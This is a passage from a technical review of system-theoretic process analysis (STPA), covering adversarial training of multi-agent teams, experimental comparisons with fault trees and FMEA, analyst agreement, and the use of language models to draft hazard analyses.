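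Each fault subtracts a fixed penalty from the Switcher's reward, so the Switcher gains from a fault only if it harms the team by more than the penalty. Without this penalty, the Switcher can disable an agent at every step, and the team becomes so cautious that it performs badly even when nothing is wrong. A variant limits the number of faults instead. Under standard assumptions, Mguni and colleagues prove that their game has the same value whether the team or the Switcher commits to its policy first, and that a simple form of the training converges to that value. The proofs do not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

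Mguni and colleagues trained teams to cross a road junction, collect food and chase a target. In all three tasks, teams trained with the Switcher earned more reward under faults than teams trained without it, though they show this only in graphs, averaged over three training runs. At the junction, the Switcher caused most of its faults where traffic crossed, entered or left, places a human analyst might also have chosen.

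However, the teams also differed in how their faulty agents behaved during training. The ordinary teams trained with faulty agents that acted at random, while the Switcher's teams trained with agents that did the worst they could. The gain may come from choosing the right agent and moment, or just from harsher training. The main experiments also set the cost of a fault to zero, so they provide little evidence about how to choose it.

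In very large teams, choosing which agents to attack is a hard problem. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for the group of agents whose failure would do the most damage. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 agents out of 1,000, and they prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their method uses recordings of the team operating normally to train a program that estimates how much reward the team would lose if particular agents turned against it. The method then adds agents to the group one at a time. The estimates had correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 with the results of real attacks in the two environments where they checked.

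The search found the most damaging group in 17 of 18 tasks. In a simulated battle with 18 of 144 agents compromised, the team's reward was 731 when the victims were random, 693 when they were the agents with the most connections, and 505 when the search chose them. Two agents counted as connected if they could observe each other. Li and colleagues explain that in battle the agents in the middle of the crowd have the most connections, but the ones at the front matter more.

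Counting connections did better in the other trained environment, a fleet of taxis. With 16 of 100 taxis compromised, it lowered the fleet's reward to 141, compared with 154 for the best version of the search. This was the only task on which the search did not do best. So a rule based on structure can work when the structure reflects what matters. This gives STPA only a little support, because a link between two agents that can see each other is very different from an arrow that carries a command.

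The search measures damage as lost reward, but a fleet that earns less is not necessarily dangerous, so the top-ranked taxi might be unable to cause any of the losses the stakeholders named. STPA starts from those losses and can begin before any agents are trained, whereas the search needs a running simulation with trained agents. However, an analyst using STPA has no obvious way to foresee that a particular agent will matter because of where it tends to stand or what it happened to learn.

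The two could work together if the search measured damage by how close a run came to the hazard, for example by the smallest value of "gap minus stopping distance" in the run. The search could then look for controllers that the analyst had left out. However, Li and colleagues kept their victims' policies fixed. They measured how much harm an attack on the chosen agents does, but did not test whether training those agents would make the team safer.

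### From a hazard to a trained agent

No published study seems to use an STPA to choose signals and agents and then train those agents against a learned adversary. The drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues comes closest, since its hazards led to a new penalty in the reward and to training in stronger wind. But the drone had a single policy, so there were no agents to choose between, and the wind followed a fixed schedule. *STPA-RL* also combines STPA with reinforcement learning, but it does so to find loss scenarios for the analyst.

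No one has measured whether STPA picks better agents than a learned search or a random draw. The arguments for STPA are reasonable, since it ties each agent to a hazard and can identify a controller that never issues an unsafe command but could correct one. A random draw is still a serious alternative, particularly in a small system, where it will often include the controllers that matter.

Researchers could run the experiment on a simulated system with eight learned controllers. Analysts would use STPA to pick three of them before seeing any results, and a learned search would also pick three. Each group would then train for the same number of steps against an adversary with the same limits, while the other five controllers stayed fixed. A new adversary would then test every version of the system for each hazard. There are only 56 possible groups of three, so the researchers could train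 all of them and see where the analysts' choice ranks.

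## How complete, repeatable and costly the analysis is

The simulated attacks leave out any signal the analyst overlooked, so it matters how much an STPA misses. Leveson and Thomas claim the method finds everything the older methods find and more, at lower cost. In a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, STPA did produce the longest lists, but it also took the most time.

### STPA against fault trees and failure mode analysis

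For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recruited 21 students who knew something about embedded software but little about safety analysis. The students formed three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or aircraft collision warning equipment. For each method, they had two hours of training and then two hours to write software safety requirements. The table gives averages over the three systems.

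| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that a method finds. Nobody had a list of right answers, so they divided each method's count by the total for all three methods. The three shares add up to 100%, which can happen only if the methods had no requirement in common or the total counts shared requirements more than once. The second explanation is more likely, because three groups studying the same train door would almost certainly find some of the same requirements. The column therefore compares the lengths of three lists, and can't show whether STPA found everything the other methods found.

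The STPA groups' lists were longer partly because these groups spent more time on them. Per minute, they listed only about 10% more than the FMEA groups, though about 45% more than the fault tree groups. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours and might have listed more without the limit.

The students did not know the hypotheses, and they were not looking for the cause of a known accident, so hindsight could not help them. Other features of the experiment favour STPA. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have built tools for STPA. The measure counts requirements but does not assess their quality. With one result per method on each system, the experiment is decent evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but weak evidence about professionals.

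Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a 2014 case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes. In it, Leveson and colleagues, who developed STPA, compared the method with ARP 4761, the aircraft industry's recommended safety assessment process. STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 missed, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Neither study included HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team asks what would happen if a flow or signal deviated from its intended value.

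The evidence on speed is mixed. Kawabe and Yanagisawa found STPA much faster than the alternatives in a study of how people interact with a four-wheel drive powertrain, cited in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016).

### What the four types guarantee

Given a control structure, an analyst who follows the four UCA types must ask the same questions about every control action in it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates one slot for each combination of controller, control action and UCA type. A language model must fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies. The braking example has three control actions (the on/off setting, pedal braking and the braking command), so it would have 12 slots, and a program could confirm that none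 was empty.

A table can still be wrong when every slot is filled. When Tetteh and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek-V3, eight of its answers stopped partway through. The tool entered "not applicable" in those slots and continued. A check for empty slots would have missed these entries, but the tool logged the replacements, so a reviewer could find them.

The guarantee also covers only what is in the diagram, and only the analysis up to the end of step 3. Oscarsson and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm found that they could clearly judge how complete their work was in most of the method, but not when searching for causes. That search took the most time, and they describe it as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of another cause. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023)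 chose to stop earlier, at one or two loss scenarios per UCA, because the possible combinations of causes multiply so quickly.

Diemert and Weber suggest that researchers could compare an analysis with the hazards that actually occur over a system's lifetime, but they consider such studies hard to carry out. Two independent analyses allow a cheaper estimate, using a formula that biologists use to count fish. If one analyst finds n₁ scenarios, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

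N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a second analyst studies the braking example and finds six loss scenarios, four of which are among the eight already listed (figures are illustrative). The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two lists contain ten different scenarios, so about two are missing. The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice both analysts will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

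### Whether two analysts agree

There is less evidence on repeatability, which Diemert and Weber define as whether different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. They did not test it, but they point out that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, so their results can differ from step 2 onwards.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compared STPA with two other methods that examine whole systems. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. The paper measured reliability by how closely a person's results matched when they repeated an analysis. Analysts who often disagree with their own earlier work are unlikely to agree more closely with each other.

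Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, measured agreement between people using CAST, a related method that uses STAMP to explain accidents after they happen. Thirty experts carried out 180 hours of analysis. Agreement was weak to moderate, though significantly higher for CAST than for the two other methods tested. An STPA analyst has no known accident to start from, so agreement on an STPA may well be lower.

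Any measure of agreement between analyses depends on when two entries count as the same. Tetteh and colleagues first matched the output of different models by label, which showed total disagreement whenever the models gave the same controller different names. They then compared words and accepted a match if two entries shared at least 40% of their combined vocabulary. "The controller brakes too late" and "Deceleration begins after the deadline" would still fail that test, since they share only the word "the". Using a program that compares meanings raised the match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points.

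Disagreement between analysts is more harmful when one analyst chooses the critical signals alone, because another might have directed the adversary at different signals. A project that can afford several analysts can reduce this harm by pooling their results. In the drone swarm wargame, for instance, the attacking team found a hazard that the defenders had overlooked.

### Fleets and cooperating vehicles

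Baumgart and Punnekkat object in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that STPA is "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems". Their example is a quarry where self-driving haulers carry crushed rock alongside a loader and an excavator with human drivers. A fleet control server directs the haulers, and an operator with a remote control can take one over, for example to remove it for repair. Their STPA of this handover identified 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the server releases a hauler to remote control when it should not, and the hauler may keep moving with nobody controlling it.

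Baumgart and Punnekkat believe that three kinds of problem escape this analysis:

- The machines may have inconsistent information about the state of the site, such as who controls a hauler.
- Two machines may each wait for a message from the other, although every message so far was correct.
- A safe state may exist that the system can't reach from its present state.

STPA examines one control action at a time, and its diagram does not record the states of the machines. One proposal is to add a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places as a system changes state. A program can then search the model for dead ends and contradictions.

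The objection is partly right. Step 4 already covers inconsistent information, which is a wrong process model, and context tables do record states. Oscarsson and colleagues also found a scenario in which a car's radio link and its own perception fail at the same time, although Baumgart and Punnekkat write that STPA cannot find scenarios that involve combinations. Deadlocks and unreachable states are harder to find because they depend on long sequences of messages, which none of the four steps requires an analyst to work through.

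Oscarsson and colleagues applied STPA to vehicles they were preparing for a competition in which cars and trucks from ten universities exchange radio messages to merge convoys and cross a junction. Workshops of four to six people produced 98 unsafe control actions (UCAs) from seven hazards and nine control loops. In one UCA, the supervisory controller switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. The team changed the design several times as the analysis exposed flaws, and concluded that STPA suited the task.

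This answers only part of the objection, because the team drew the boundary around the driving module of a single vehicle and treated other vehicles as sources of messages. For example, two cars might travel 5 metres apart at 20 metres per second (again, illustrative figures). If the front car sends a radio message when it brakes, and the rear car brakes equally hard 0.1 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 2 metres. If the message is lost and the rear car needs half a second to react to its own radar, it would need a gap of at least 10 metres to avoid a collision, so the cars collide.

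Whoever chose the 5-metre gap between the cars assumed that the message would arrive. An analyst who studied only the front car would have no reason to question that gap, and one who studied only the rear car might take it as given. With STPA, an analyst can model both cars, and whatever sets the distance between them, in one control structure. This can be difficult in practice because two companies may have built the cars, and neither may have the information or authority to analyse both.

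### Systems that change while they run

A system can also change its own behaviour after the analysis is finished. Diemert and Weber deal with this by treating each change as a control action. In a self-adaptive system, a managed part does the work, while a managing part monitors it and changes its settings. Their extension of STPA provides a standard control structure for the managing part and sorts changes into four types:

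- **Type 0** does not affect safety functions.
- **Type I** selects from options that designers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- **Type II** selects from options that are safe only in certain conditions.
- **Type III** uses options that designers could not list or check in advance, so the system has to assess them while it runs.

The type determines what the analyst must consider. For Type II, this includes whether the managing part could apply an option when that option's conditions do not hold.

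Suppose the braking controller could switch between a dry-road rule, which brakes at 35 metres, and a wet-road rule, which brakes at 60 metres (illustrative values). If the managing software selected the dry-road rule on a wet road, that would be a new unsafe control action. The car would hit the obstacle, as it did on the wet road in LS-8, but the analyst could also ask why the software selected the wrong rule.

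Diemert and Weber applied the extension to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 UCAs respectively. One UCA occurs when the underwater vehicle's software sets a speed too high for its sensors after one sensor's measurement rate has changed. The examples show that the extension is usable, but they don't show whether it finds more than ordinary STPA, a comparison Diemert and Weber left to future work.

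### Labour, and lists written by language models

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The paper calls this growth exponential, but its figures imply linear growth, with each control action adding at most 16 scenarios. Even so, at an illustrative 15 minutes per scenario, 320 scenarios would take 80 hours.

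*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives cost as one reason few developers outside traditional safety-critical industries use STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a trial by one or two people to learn what the method costs and what it finds.

Language models make writing the analysis very cheap. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. For less than two dollars, it listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes. A person who spent one minute reviewing each hazard would need more than 19 hours. The model and a human supervisor then merged the list into 50 hazards, still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some of the 50, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features rather than hazardous states.

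The entries have improved. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the UCAs that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In the 2025 test of the *LLM-Integrated Framework*, GPT-4o received the losses, hazards and control structure of an example from the *STPA Handbook*, which people had prepared in steps 1 and 2. Of its UCAs, 78% were correct and useful, 12% were correct but useless, and 10% were wrong, while 98% of its loss scenarios were useful. However, the handbook has been public since 2018, so the model may have seen the example in training. The percentages also don't account for UCAs the model missed.

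Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured omissions of components rather than of unsafe control actions (UCAs). They gave four language models 100 patents and asked for components such as sensors and actuators, for which they had reference answers.

| Procedure | Real components found | Listed components that were correct |
|---|---|---|
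| One question | 66% | 57% |
| Four questions, answers pooled | 92% | 17% |
| Four questions, then four rounds of checking | 81% | 74% |

The checking removed most of the false entries but also discarded some real components. Every UCA that involves a missing component is also lost. If the models find sensors and actuators independently, each with a probability of 81%, they find both in a pair only about 66% of the time. Chen and Fleming then had a program combine the components into possible UCAs, which raised the average from 4 to 111 per patent. They report the number of combinations but not how many were valid. The four models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

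The choice of model also changes the result. Tetteh and colleagues ran the same tool with five models on three systems, including automatic emergency braking. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When four of the models repeated the analyses with different random seeds, the counts usually varied by no more than 12%. Consistent counts from one model therefore don't mean that another model would produce a similar number. The counts also don't show which model was more accurate, since the longer list may contain trivial entries and the shorter one may miss some UCAs.

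Models also make things up, including safety standards. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 prompts to provoke this and other faults, such as leaving out a UCA type. When they added 21 rules to the model's instructions, the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. Their tool also checks cited standards against a list and flags vague words such as "adequate". These checks catch some errors of form, but a UCA that passes them can still be false.

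### How reviewers can miss what the model missed

Human reviewers can correct false entries more easily than they can notice missing ones. Siddique argues that reading a model's analysis first narrows what engineers look for, because they adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard they find that it did not list. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of their effort, but this is a judgement based on general automation research, not on an experiment with safety engineers.

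For illustration, suppose a model finds half of the hazards and an engineer working alone would find 60%. If the two work independently, together they find 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. If reading the model's list first halves the engineer's chance of finding each hazard the model missed, the total falls to 65%. If that chance falls below 20%, the engineer would have found more hazards working alone. In practice, analysts and models may miss the same hazards.

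In one arrangement Siddique describes, engineers finish their own analysis before asking a model to look for gaps. This saves less labour because the engineers still do the full analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* took the less laborious approach of having a language model draft the loss scenarios. The paper warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider, and describes the results as candidates, not a complete list.

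Candidate scenarios are more useful for choosing disturbances to simulate than for writing a final safety report. Checking a false scenario about the measured gap takes some simulation runs and a judgement about whether it could happen on a real road. If the analysis misses a scenario, it adds no work during testing, and the engineers may learn of it only from an accident.
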